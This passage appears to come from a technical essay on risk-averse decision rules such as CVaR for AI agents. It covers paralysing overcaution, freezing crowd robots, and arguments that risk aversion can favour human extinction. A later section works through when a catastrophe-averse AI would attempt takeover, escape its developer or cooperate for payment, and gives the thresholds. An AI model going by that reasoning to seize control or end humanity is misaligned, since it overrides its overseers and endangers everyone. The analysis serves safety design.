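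A steeper curve alone can reduce the preferred harm as much as the distortion in the table above, which cuts it from $143.5 million to $1 million. If K is about $70,000 instead of $10 million, a risk-neutral agent also prefers a harm of $1 million in this gamble.

If the chance of harm rises to 2% and the benefit stays at 0.3L, the CVaR agent now refuses the gamble at every size, down to a few cents. The risk-neutral agent with the steep curve still takes the gamble but reduces its preferred harm to about $480,000. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so it produces hardly any caution about small stakes, whereas a distortion produces the same proportional caution at every size. The distortion is therefore useful to a designer who wants an agent to avoid a kind of action altogether once the odds are poor enough, but unnecessary for one who only wants to limit the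 size of the damage.

The steep curve would also make the agent spend far more to prevent harm than the damage is worth, even when no risk is involved. It counts a $1 million harm that is sure to occur as more than $15 million, compared with $1.1 million on the gentler curve.

Philosophers also disagree about whether to distort probabilities at all once the costs are right. Expected-utility theorists say that if the cost scale already includes everything that makes large harms bad, a 1% chance of a cost of 100 is no worse than a certain cost of 1. Buchak replies that a reasonable person can care about features of a whole gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is, as well as about each outcome separately. Her defence concerns what rationality permits. It doesn't show that designers ought to build this attitude into an agent that acts for other people, and the villagers with the 1.1% risk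 would probably object to it.

### Units of money and units of badness

Majumdar and Pavone compare positive homogeneity to a change of currency. The comparison works if losses measure disvalue, so that an outcome with twice the loss is by definition twice as bad. Disvalue has no natural unit, so doubling every number on the scale should not change an agent's choices. A gamble whose outcomes really are twice as bad doesn't call for extra caution either, because the numbers already include any extra badness that comes with size.

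The argument that homogeneity is harmless fails if losses must be in money, as Majumdar and Pavone require. Whether losing two million dollars is twice as bad as losing one million depends on who loses it and what they have left, so homogeneity becomes a doubtful claim about large losses. A designer can avoid this problem by measuring losses in disvalue, but then the score is no longer a sum of money that anyone could deposit.

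The curve c also breaks other axioms when losses are measured in dollars. Adding a sure loss of $1 million to every outcome moves the other losses further up the curve, so translation invariance fails. Subadditivity and comonotone additivity fail because two harms in the same outcome have more disvalue together than the sum of their separate disvalues. Monotonicity and law invariance still hold, and so does convexity, the weaker principle that the risk of a blend of two options is no greater than the same blend of their risks. A designer who adopts the curve can still rely on all six axioms for disvalue, but not for dollar losses such as repair bills.

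### Does cost function hacking return?

Majumdar and Pavone offered distortion risk measures partly as a way to avoid cost function hacking. A designer who curves the cost scale to compensate for the measure's linearity is adjusting penalties again, and must also choose a distortion.

Rheinberger and Treich describe a similar calculation by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. To estimate the benefit of preventing human extinction in 2100, he multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each and got $336 quadrillion. The US Environmental Protection Agency's figure was about $8 million per life when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. Posner deliberately used a high figure to reflect the horror of extinction, but that reason could equally have justified $20 million or $200 million.

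Some European regulators make the same kind of choice when they set the highest acceptable frequency for accidents that kill at least a given number of people. If the limit is inversely proportional to the square of that number, accidents with ten times as many deaths have to be 100 times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich mainly object that such criteria lack a good theoretical basis.

An agent's behavior may not reveal whether its designer has applied the curve to the right quantity, probability or cost. One agent might use the square-root distortion and linear costs, while another uses true probabilities and a cost equal to the loss squared. For a risk with a single possible loss L of probability p, the first agent's score is √p × L and the second's is p × L², which is the square of the first, so both agents rank all such risks identically. Their rankings can differ only when a gamble has several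 possible losses. An even chance of losing 100 or 200 is as bad as a certain loss of 171 for the first agent and 158 for the second. A designer who tunes both settings using only single-loss risks could offset an error in one with an opposite error in the other and never notice.

There is a more careful way to find the curve, and two of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich review used it. A person compares pairs of gambles with the same odds:

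1. In one gamble, the worse outcome is x₀ deaths and the milder outcome is R deaths. In the other, the milder outcome is only r deaths, and the person says what number x₁ in place of x₀ would make the two gambles equally bad.
2. The person repeats the comparison with x₁ in place of x₀, which gives a new number x₂.
3. The step from x₀ to x₁ and the step from x₁ to x₂ each balance the same improvement from R to r, so they are equal steps in disvalue.

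Any distortion the person applies puts the same weight on the worse outcome in every gamble, as long as the order of the outcomes doesn't change, so it cancels out and leaves the curve. The designer learns the curve from people's judgements about harm before seeing what the robot does, so this isn't hacking in Majumdar and Pavone's sense.

In both studies, most participants' curves gave each further death less weight, the opposite of what catastrophe aversion requires. A separate experiment on road accidents estimated that people weight deaths as if raising their number to the power 0.84, which makes 1,000 deaths about 331 times as bad as one. If a designer gives that curve to a CVaR agent with an alpha of 1%, a 1% chance of 100 deaths scores about 48 and a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths scores about 33. The agent then prefers the risk of the larger disaster, because CVaR weights probabilities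 linearly inside the tail and so does nothing to offset the curve. The square-root distortion gives small probabilities enough extra weight to offset it, and scores the same two risks at about 4.8 and 10.5, so the larger disaster ranks as worse.

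## Extreme settings, excessive pessimism and inaction

With alpha at 5%, an agent that minimises CVaR will accept a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion disaster for a gain of about $200,000. A designer who thinks that gain is too small can lower alpha so that the agent requires a larger one. The required gain rises to about $10 million at an alpha of 0.1% and to $10 billion at an alpha of one in 500,000. At an alpha of one in a million, the agent refuses whatever the gain.

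But the same alpha applies to everything else the agent does. It refuses the test gamble whenever the chance of harm p is at least alpha, however small the harm is. With alpha at one in a million, a robot with a one-in-100,000 chance of dropping a cup would not carry it across a kitchen for $1 million on delivery. (It would do so for $1 million in advance, because then even a broken cup leaves its owner better off.)

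When alpha is above p, the largest ratio of harm to benefit that the agent accepts is alpha/p − 1:

| Alpha | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (risk-neutral) | 9 | 99 | 999 | 999,999 |
| 20% | 1 | 19 | 199 | 199,999 |
| 5% | refuses | 4 | 49 | 49,999 |
| 1% | refuses | refuses | 9 | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | refuses | refuses | refuses | 999 |
| One in a million | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

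At an alpha of 0.1%, the agent turns down a 0.1% chance of a scratch but accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a harm 999 times the benefit. No value of alpha makes it both strict about rare disasters and relaxed about common mishaps. If a designer wants the agent to accept a one-in-a-million chance of harm only when the harm is at most 100 times the benefit, alpha has to be about one in 10,000, and the agent will then refuse any act with a greater than one-in-10,000 chance of doing any harm.

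### When doing nothing is also risky

These refusals depend on the assumption that doing nothing causes no loss. The controller in the first section's chemical plant could raise output for a gain of 100, with a 1% chance of a net loss of 900 instead. At an alpha of 5%, it left the settings alone. Now suppose a valve is sticking, so leaving the settings alone carries a 3% chance of the same loss.

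| Alpha | CVaR of raising output | CVaR of leaving the settings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 540 |
| 2% | 400 | 900 |
| 1% or less | 900 | 900 |

The controller now raises output at an alpha of 5%. At 1% or less it has no preference, although leaving the settings alone is three times as likely to end in an accident. Any small difference in the worst loss then determines its choice. If an accident after raising output caused a loss of 901, the controller would leave the settings alone, tripling the chance of an accident to reduce the worst loss by one unit.

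A disaster that the agent can't influence also changes what it refuses. Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of losing 100 and otherwise gains 50. A CVaR agent that judges the gamble by itself refuses it at any alpha below 30%. But suppose the agent instead measures its city's total losses, and the city has a 0.1% chance of an enormous earthquake. At an alpha of 0.1%, the worst outcomes are the ones with the earthquake. The gamble lowers the average loss in those outcomes by 35, the same as in outcomes without the earthquake, so the agent accepts it as a risk-neutral agent would.

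More generally, if the earthquake has probability q and alpha is no larger than q, the agent judges small independent gambles as if its alpha were alpha/q. At an alpha of 0.01%, this ratio is 10%, and the agent refuses again. Whether an agent will be paralysed therefore depends on both alpha and which background disasters the loss includes.

### Agents that learn from the worst outcome

Machine-learning researchers ran into extreme pessimism decades ago. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the long-run cost of each action in each situation and moves it towards what the agent experiences. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a version that minimises the worst possible total cost instead of the average. Written for costs, its update is

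new estimate = max(old estimate, c + γ × lowest estimate in the next situation)

where c is the immediate cost and γ is the discount factor. The estimate can rise but never fall. One accident therefore fixes it for good, however many later attempts go well.

Heger's own example makes the minimax rule look reasonable. In the version given in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), one policy brings an average benefit of 311 but may bring only 44, while the other always brings 310. Both also bring the same small later benefit. The minimax learner gives up one unit of average benefit to avoid the bad case, and plenty of people would do the same.

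The rule did worse in a 2003 test by Gaskett, which García and Fernández also describe. The test used a "cliff world", where an agent has to reach a goal near a drop and chance affects what happens. The learner was so pessimistic that the rule could do more harm than good. This is probably because, if the agent can slip at any step, a long enough run of slips could take it over the edge from almost anywhere. Every route then has much the same worst case, so the learner has little reason to head for the goal.

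Gaskett tried a compromise that values the next situation by a weighted average of its best and worst available actions. With equal weights, the agent was as pessimistic as Heger's, though it sometimes reached the goal. The agent applies the average again at every step, so the pessimism compounds even with equal weights. The method also guards against the agent's own worst choice rather than against bad luck.

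Heger suggested a different way to soften the worst-case rule, which is to ignore bad results whose probability is below alpha. That amounts to minimising VaR, so the agent is less timid only because it ignores the rare disasters that worried the designer. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Mihatsch and Neuneier called the pure worst-case rule "typically too restrictive".

### The freezing robot

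The best-known case of machine inaction involves robots moving through crowds. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes planners that classify every forward path as unsafe once their surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stops or makes pointless manoeuvres.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists uncertainty as one cause of robots freezing in crowds. A planner that predicts each pedestrian separately becomes less sure of everyone's position the further ahead it looks, until the places where somebody might be cover the whole way forward. Trautman and Krause, however, argued that uncertainty has little to do with the problem. In his doctoral thesis at Caltech, Trautman explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person will walk. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, and the planner doesn't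 consider that they might make one.

Trautman tested this in 488 runs through a Caltech dining hall. At about one person per square metre, his best planner, which expects people to cooperate, did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner without that expectation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler reactive planner failed once density passed 0.55 people per square metre. Evasion could also be dangerous, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

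The trouble lay in these robots' model of the world. They were not minimising CVaR, but even if they had been, a milder alpha would not have helped much. If a robot believes that moving forward has a 60% chance of a collision, then even at an alpha of 100% it will move only if the harm is less than two-thirds of the benefit. If a better model cuts that chance to 0.1%, a robot with an alpha of 5% will accept a harm up to 49 times the benefit. A designer with a frozen robot should probably check its predictions before changing its attitude to risk.

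Some recent crowd-navigation systems use CVaR, and their designers have also had to deal with excessive caution. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) uses CVaR as a safety constraint and raises the permitted risk level, up to a fixed bound, where free space is limited. *DiffCVaR* (2026) also avoids a fixed risk level, because a conservative one can make a robot overly cautious in a dense crowd. Instead, the robot learns to choose its risk level and safety margin along with its movements.

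Both methods get the robot moving by shifting the refusal threshold. They can relax it in tight spaces, where a mistake may be most likely to hurt someone. The fixed bound in the 2025 method limits how far the threshold can relax, but if a designer who fears one-in-a-million disasters sets the bound at one in a million, the robot is no freer to move than before.

### Blindness to success

An agent can also end up doing nothing when its objective favours acting. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to 32 in total. The short route passes through a zone that has a guard 20% of the time, and the guard charges a random fee that averages 32. The expected fee is therefore 6.4, and the short route is best on average, but the long route is best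 for CVaR at an alpha of 5%.

The standard method runs a batch of 400 attempts and learns from the worst 5%, which is 20 attempts. Here are the results as losses, where a negative loss is a net gain:

| Agent | Average loss | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral learner | −4 | 63 |
| Standard CVaR learner | 32 | 32 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' method | −2 | 7 |

The standard CVaR learner avoided the guard and never reached the target. It took the long route in up to half of its training attempts, but it learned only from the worst 5% of attempts, which never included those. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". After about ten rounds, the worst 20 attempts in most batches were all failures with the same loss of 32. Learning then stopped, because the method relies on differences between the losses of those attempts and the cut-off, and there were none.

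Larger batches don't solve the problem. Suppose a fraction β of attempts share the same worst result, and β is greater than alpha. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n rounds, with N attempts in each, is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − alpha)²)

With β at 25%, α at 5% and 400 attempts per round, the chance of escaping within a million rounds is below one in ten million. A larger N lowers it further.

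A distributional learner trained for CVaR failed in the same way, also scoring 32 on both measures. In a simulated server-allocation task with rare surges in demand and an alpha of 1%, the standard CVaR learner kept eight servers running all the time. Greenberg and colleagues' agent normally kept five and added more during a surge. Its CVaR was 17% lower and its average cost 33% lower. In a driving game, the standard learner stayed too far behind the car it was following and did worse than the risk-neutral learner even on CVaR.

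The long route's CVaR is far below 32, so inaction in the maze was a failure of training, not of the objective. A remedy for blindness may therefore leave the refusal threshold unchanged.

The obvious remedy is to start with a mild alpha and tighten it, but this did not work on its own for Greenberg and colleagues. They lowered alpha steadily from 100% to the target over the first 80% of training, and the agent learned to prefer the short, risky route. That route was better while alpha was mild, and by the time alpha was strict, the long route no longer appeared in the batches. The method worked only when they also made difficult conditions more common during training. If a guard were always present, for instance, the average fee would be 32 instead of 6.4, and even a risk-neutral learner would have reason to take the long route.

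This requires some control over the training conditions, usually in a simulator, and someone must have built the danger into that simulator. The strictest alpha in the experiments was 1%, far above one in a million.

Later researchers have found the same difficulties. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) reports that a small alpha wastes most of the agent's experience and can leave it with nothing to learn from. It proposes training a mixture of policies. *Return Capping* (2025) warns that gradual tightening can leave an agent stuck with the best risk-neutral behaviour when that is very different from the best behaviour for CVaR. Even when tightening works, training ends at the same alpha, so a perfectly trained agent would still refuse everything it would have refused without the schedule.

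### Mixtures and smoother distortions

Changing the objective can remove the outright refusals. For a general distortion g, the test gamble is acceptable when L/b is at most 1/g(p) − 1. The agent refuses the gamble regardless of the benefit only if g(p) equals 1, which CVaR's distortion reaches at p = alpha. Giving some weight to the ordinary expected loss keeps g below 1 for every harm that isn't certain, so a large enough benefit can always justify the risk. The table gives the largest acceptable ratio of harm to benefit for CVaR and three alternatives.

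| Measure | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.1% | refuses | refuses | refuses | 999 |
| Half expected loss, half CVaR at 0.1% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,997 |
| Square-root distortion | 2.2 | 9 | 31 | 999 |
| 99% expected loss, 1% CVaR at one in a million | 8.2 | 49 | 90 | 99 |

The half-and-half mixture reduces inaction only slightly. Once the chance of harm reaches alpha, the agent acts only if the benefit is at least about as large as the harm, whether that chance is 0.1% or 1%. This minimum benefit depends on how much weight the mixture gives to CVaR. With 10% of the weight on CVaR, the agent would accept harms up to almost nine times the benefit when the chance of harm is 0.1%.

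The mixture in the bottom row comes closest to what the worried designer wanted, but an agent using it is just as strict about a one-in-a-million chance of a broken cup as about the same chance of a catastrophe.

The square-root distortion gives one-in-a-million harms the same weight as CVaR at 0.1% does, but it never makes an agent refuse outright. To avoid a refusal threshold, a measure must give some weight to even the best outcomes, as the square-root distortion does. Smoothness is not enough, because an agent using a smooth distortion that reaches 1 at p = 5% refuses everything it would refuse under CVaR at 5%, and more.

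*RCSP* (2026) uses a kind of mixture to steer a robot among moving obstacles. It simulates each candidate movement under many possible futures, then scores the movement by its average progress minus λ times the CVaR of a separate danger score, such as how close the robot comes to an obstacle. In the test gamble, with progress b when nothing goes wrong and danger L when something does, the score is (1 − p)b − λL once p reaches the threshold. The robot will therefore accept a likely harm if b is large enough. A designer can use λ to adjust how timid the robot is without changing alpha, but has to decide how much progress offsets a near miss.

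### A limit on the tail

A designer can also use CVaR only to limit harm and have the agent pursue the best average result within that limit. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which a robot learns to reach its goal efficiently under safety constraints through a training method that uses CVaR.

With alpha at one in a million and the ceiling at $1,000, the kitchen robot can now carry its cup, because the CVaR of breaking a $5 cup is $5. A delivery van with a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 million crash must stay where it is, however valuable its cargo. The ceiling removes refusals over trivial harms. Changing alpha cannot do this without also making the agent less cautious about disasters. For harms above $1,000, the refusal threshold remains and may be stricter, because benefits no longer offset harms in the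 tail.

García and Fernández's first complaint about constrained methods is that a designer can easily set the limit too high or too low. These methods also have a problem when no option meets the limit. In the plant with the sticking valve, a ceiling of 500 at an alpha of 1% rules out both raising output and leaving the settings alone, since each has a CVaR of 900. Choosing the option that exceeds the ceiling by less doesn't help, because both exceed it by the same amount. The designer has to add another rule, such as comparing average losses, for the controller to choose a 1% chance of an accident over a 3% chance.

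## When weight on the worst outcomes favours drastic action

Refusing to act protects an agent from the worst outcomes only if doing nothing is safe. If the agent believes the future may go terribly wrong without its intervention, extra weight on the worst outcomes can favour drastic action.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022, published in *The Monist* in 2024), Pettigrew argues that a moderately risk-averse person who wants to do the most good may have to prefer an earlier end to humanity. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent global priority is to secure a long and good future. He keeps the longtermists' scale of value and changes only their decision rule.

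### Pettigrew's model

In Pettigrew's example, a rich donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Pettigrew measures outcomes by total human happiness minus total suffering. His unit is a year of extraordinarily pleasurable life, which the table lists as a loss of −1. The last column gives the weight of each future under the risk-averse rule described below.

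| Future | Loss | Probability | Weight at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | −10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | −10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | +10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long futures last a billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time. Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. Each charity changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion.

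The Happy Future Fund has a much higher expected value than saving a hundred young children. In expectation, it adds about a billion of those excellent years, whereas saving the children would add about 7,000 ordinary ones.

Pettigrew replaces expected value with Buchak's version of rank-dependent utility. Because he applies it to total welfare without any further curve, it amounts to a distortion risk measure with g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k. This gives the expected loss when k is 1 and the worse-of-two-draws measure when k is 2. When k is 1.5, which Pettigrew calls moderate risk aversion, an even chance of 100 good things or none is worth about as much as 35 for certain.

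With that setting, the Happy Future Fund worsens the score by about 9 million units and the Quiet End Foundation improves it by about as much. The ranking changes at a k of about 1.41. It changes mostly because the long, happy future is so improbable that its weight falls by a factor of more than 300, while the weight on misery rises by only half.

His argument has four premises:

1. The right choice for a person is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some attitudes of the person's own and some that morality sets.
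2. The correct decision theory is Buchak's.
3. In moral choices, people should use their own probabilities and attitude to risk, if these are reasonable, but should value outcomes by moral goodness.
4. On present evidence, a moderately risk-averse person who does this will rank the Quiet End Foundation first.

A second argument extends the conclusion to all donors, whatever their attitude to risk. It replaces the donor's attitude with a combination of the attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the cautious. Pettigrew imagines eight roped climbers whose leader can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. He thinks she should turn back if three of them would, even though the other five would go on. Most people are risk-averse, and future populations probably will be too, so even a donor who likes risk should choose the Quiet End Foundation.

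Pettigrew doesn't recommend that anyone act on this. He expects many readers to think the result refutes the longtermists' values or their consequentialism, but he stays agnostic himself.

### The same choice under CVaR

Suppose that if humanity continues, it has an 89% chance of flourishing (a loss of −100), a 10% chance of dying out anyway (a loss of zero) and a 1% chance of lasting misery (a loss of 100). An agent can let humanity continue or bring about extinction now, which also has a loss of zero. The expected loss of continuing is −88, so a risk-neutral agent lets humanity continue.

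For a CVaR agent with an alpha of 5%, the worst outcomes contain all of the misery and some of the extinction, but none of the flourishing. The CVaR of continuing is 1/0.05 = 20, which is worse than zero, so the agent chooses extinction. Flourishing begins to count only once alpha passes 11%, and from there

CVaR = (0.01 × 100 − (alpha − 0.11) × 100) / alpha

This reaches zero at an alpha of 12%, where the preference flips. In general, with a chance e of extinction anyway, a chance p of misery with loss M, and a benefit F from flourishing, the agent lets humanity continue only if

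alpha ≥ e + p(1 + M/F)

This is the acceptance condition for the test gamble with e added. Perversely, a 10% background risk of extinction leads the agent with an alpha of 5% to make human extinction certain. Without that risk, and with the same 1% chance of misery, the threshold would be 2% and the agent would not cause extinction.

In Pettigrew's own model, a CVaR agent prefers the Quiet End Foundation at every alpha from about one in ten million up to 99.999%. CVaR ignores the best outcomes, and the best outcome in this model, the long, happy future, has a probability of only one in 100,000. Even an agent with an alpha of 99.999%, which is risk-neutral for almost every practical purpose, would give that future no weight.

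### Replies to Pettigrew

One reply is to reject the welfare scale. A flourishing civilisation produces art and science, which may have value beyond the pleasure they give, and a miserable one lacks them but contains nothing correspondingly bad. Pettigrew accepts that this could reverse the ranking. At a k of 1.5, the happy future would have to be more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumed, and at 1.6 more than about eight times. But he doubts that the mere existence of intelligent beings adds value in a world where they only suffer. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't change the ranking if it multiplies every loss by the same factor, because the rule is positively homogeneous.

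Making the flourishing outcome better may not change a CVaR agent's choice. In the three-outcome version, no benefit from flourishing, however large, sways an agent with an alpha below 11%.

The probabilities matter more. Pettigrew finds that his result holds for any prior chance of extinction when k is at least 1.5. But if the long, happy future had a 50% chance and lasting misery were still a hundred times less likely, k would have to exceed about 7.7 for the Quiet End Foundation to be the preferred choice.

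Another reply is to limit how risk-averse a person may be. The limit would have to be strict, because the ranking changes at a level of risk aversion where an even chance of 100 good things or none is worth about 38 for certain, which is hard to call unreasonable. A designer can choose a milder distortion for an artificial agent, but can't tell which distortions are mild enough without knowing how likely each future is.

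Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute the need to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They imagine two policies that give the same chances of the same pattern of benefits and differ only in which person, Ann or Bob, gets which benefit. Buchak's theory allows both people to prefer the first policy. If their preferences showed what was good for them, the first policy would be better for everyone, yet an impartial planner has no reason to favour it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably don't reflect people's interests.

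Future people raise a further difficulty, since a choice can determine who will exist and how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a parent who can have a timid child with an uncertain life now or a bold child with a merely satisfied life later. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favours having the other, so the rule implies that the other choice was right.

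Moral constraints could also rule out ending humanity before any calculation starts. Pettigrew considers a duty to earlier generations, who worked and sacrificed on the understanding that humanity would continue. He answers that they wanted it to continue in a good way, so the duty doesn't forbid extinction as an escape from universal misery. A duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent would be harder to satisfy. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this duty explains the climbing case better than Pettigrew's principle does, though they don't claim that the duty exists. They also doubt that extinction could be voluntary. The realistic means, such as a war with nuclear and biological weapons, would make lasting misery more likely.

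They suggest reducing the danger of misery directly, for instance by working against permanent totalitarianism. They argue that, for a given cut in the chance of misery, it is better to make good futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. This is true in Buchak's theory, which gives every outcome some weight, but not always for CVaR. In the three-outcome version, a CVaR agent with an alpha of 5% gives a score of zero to turning the 1% chance of misery into flourishing, to turning it into extinction, and to ending humanity at once, so it has no reason to prefer the first.

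Finally, someone can treat the conclusion as evidence against the decision rule. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give an example in which the rule looks odd even to someone who accepts extinction. Civilisations on two planets will either both become dystopias, with probability 30%, or both become utopias. Humanity can end itself now, or first wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet. With utopia worth 100, dystopia −100 and k at 2, the rule rejects the gamble on either planet alone. But it ranks extinction now, with a measured loss of 2, above waiting, with a measured loss of 15.5, although waiting might prevent the other gamble. A CVaR agent ranks the two options the same way only when alpha is between 45% and 60%. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether the example is a good reason to abandon Buchak's theory.

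### Seizing control to prevent disasters

A catastrophe-averse AI might also try to take over the world to make it safe. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill respond to this worry in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), where they propose giving AI systems exponential utility over resources and paying them to cooperate. Such an AI cares so much about catastrophes that, in one of their examples, it gives up a near-certainty of unlimited gains to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000. A successful takeover could remove risks like that.

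They answer that the AI cares almost as much about mitigating a catastrophe as about preventing it. In their example, the AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and each dollar buys one blue paperclip. There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. Takeover has a 50% chance of success and would prevent the catastrophe. If the AI cooperates, it has a 51% chance of receiving $394, which it can spend whether or not the catastrophe happens.

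| Outcome | Loss | If it rebels | If it cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated catastrophe | 2,000 | 10% | 9.8% |
| Mitigated catastrophe | 1,606 | 0 | 10.2% |
| No catastrophe and no gain | 0 | 40% | 39.2% |
| Payment without catastrophe | −394 | 0 | 40.8% |
| Successful takeover | any benefit, however large | 50% | 0 |

The AI weights a loss x in proportion to e^(x/100), so lowering a loss by 394 removes about 98% of its weight. The 10.2% chance of a mitigated catastrophe is therefore about as bad as a 0.2% chance of an unmitigated one. The AI cooperates because cooperating carries the equivalent of a 9.998% chance of unmitigated catastrophe, compared with 10% for rebelling.

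The smallest sufficient payment is

100 × ln(10.2 / (10 − 9.8)) ≈ $393

As long as the catastrophe is large, its size does not appear in this formula. The logarithm is defined only if cooperating lowers the chance of unmitigated catastrophe. If the AI put its chance of being paid at 49%, cooperating would leave a 10.2% chance of unmitigated catastrophe, and no payment would be enough.

Thornley and MacAskill admit that a risk-averse AI that valued only human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse, and they advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation. Pettigrew's conclusion is the same, but here it doesn't depend on distorted probabilities, and the utility curve can make it far more extreme. With the same setting, an AI would prefer extinction, counted as a loss of zero, to any future with more than about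 a one-in-500-million chance of a loss of 2,000.

Readers have objected that some catastrophes leave nothing to mitigate. If an all-out war will decide everything, a few hundred dollars may be worthless unless they help to win it. Thornley replies that almost any goal allows an AI to "bank" some success early, for example by making paperclips now. In his example, honest advice has a 99% chance of leading to catastrophe, and rebelling has a 50% chance of leading to unmitigated catastrophe. The AI needs at least a 49.5% chance of banking to prefer honest advice. That chance seems plausible for an AI that wants paperclips, but an AI that wants some event never to happen would have little to bank.

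Another objection is that remaining dependent on the developer is also dangerous for the AI, since the developer may one day stop the payments through error or a change in politics. The AI might accept one risky escape attempt to avoid years of this dependence. A defender can answer that an AI with this utility function cares almost entirely about its next few hundred dollars. At $10 a day, it would earn $400 in 40 days, so dangers years away would hardly matter to it.

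### The mitigation answer under CVaR

The answer fails for a CVaR agent in the same example. At an alpha of 9.8% or less, the worst outcomes are all unmitigated catastrophes whichever option the agent chooses, so both options score 2,000 (lower is better) and the agent has no preference. It cooperates at an alpha between 9.8% and about 10.05%, and rebels above that. At an alpha of 20%, for instance, rebelling scores 1,000 and cooperating scores about 1,799.

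A CVaR agent values losses linearly, so $394 removes only about 20% of the badness of the catastrophe, compared with 98% under exponential utility. At an alpha of 20%, the developer would have to offer the agent about $1,961 to cooperate, which is nearly enough to cancel the whole catastrophe. If the catastrophe were a million times larger, the payment would have to be nearly a million times larger.

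A designer also cannot rely on the agent's indifference at small alphas. If the measure gives any weight to the ordinary expected loss, a large enough gain from takeover makes the agent prefer rebellion.

A failed takeover would normally cost the agent something, and this can deter it. Suppose a catastrophe with loss M has a probability of 0.1%, alpha is 5%, and an attempted takeover again has an even chance of preventing the catastrophe but brings an extra loss K if it fails. Ignoring any small payment, the scores are

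Cooperate: 0.001 × M / 0.05 = 0.02M

Rebel: 0.0005 × M / 0.05 + K = 0.01M + K

The agent rebels when K is less than 1% of M. A penalty that deters it from seizing control to prevent a flood may therefore not deter it from doing so to prevent a pandemic.

Thornley and MacAskill also recommend goals built around following instructions within fixed constraints, so that an egregious violation itself counts as the catastrophe. That safeguard does work for a CVaR agent. If any takeover attempt, successful or not, counts as a loss of at least M, then rebelling scores at least M, compared with 0.02M for cooperating.

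## Many decisions, long horizons and many copies

Most of the examples so far involve a single choice. A robot makes thousands of choices, learns between them, and may run the same software as a million other robots. Its designer has to decide when to apply the risk measure and whose losses to include. Either decision can change what the robot does, even if alpha and the probabilities stay the same.

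### Rejecting now what it would accept later

In the simplest approach, the agent applies a static measure to its total loss once, at the start. Majumdar and Pavone use a two-step tree with an alpha of two-thirds to show that a static CVaR can give contradictory assessments of risk. The losses below show the same pattern. The two branches are equally likely, and so are the three losses on each branch.

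| Branch | Possible losses | CVaR once the agent is on the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10, −12, −14 | −1 |
| Right | 20, −22, −22 | −1 |

After the first step, the worst two-thirds of outcomes on either branch are the two largest losses, which average −1, so the agent would accept the plan. At the start, the worst two-thirds are four of the six losses (20, 10, −12 and −14), which average +1. The agent therefore rejects the plan, although it knows it would accept the same plan after the first step on either branch.

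The two judgements differ because the tail calculated at the start contains all three losses on the left branch but only one on the right. At the start, the agent in effect judges the left branch at an alpha of 1 and the right branch at 1/3. Once it is on a branch, it uses 2/3 again.

The agent can also contradict itself in the opposite direction, accepting a risk at first and rejecting it later. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control*, describe a process that moves up or down twice and produces a loss of 100 if the two moves differ. The agent assumes that the chance of an upward move is either 40% or 60%, and it uses whichever gives the higher expected loss. This measure is coherent, but it isn't CVaR. At the start, the expected loss is 48 under both assumptions, so the agent prefers the process to a certain loss of 50. After the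 first move, whether up or down, the higher expected loss is 60, so the agent prefers the certain loss.

### Abandoning a plan

A static CVaR agent can also abandon its own plan without having learned anything unexpected. Suppose a chemical plant's controller has an alpha of 5%, and there is a 4% chance of a leak. If a leak occurs, the controller can either shut the plant down, for a guaranteed loss of 50, or attempt a repair, which has a 90% chance of a loss of 10 and a 10% chance of a loss of 200. Without a leak there is no loss.

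At the start, every outcome with a leak falls within the worst 5%, where CVaR is a plain average. The repair has an average loss of 29, so the two plans score

Repair: 0.04 × 29 / 0.05 = 23.2

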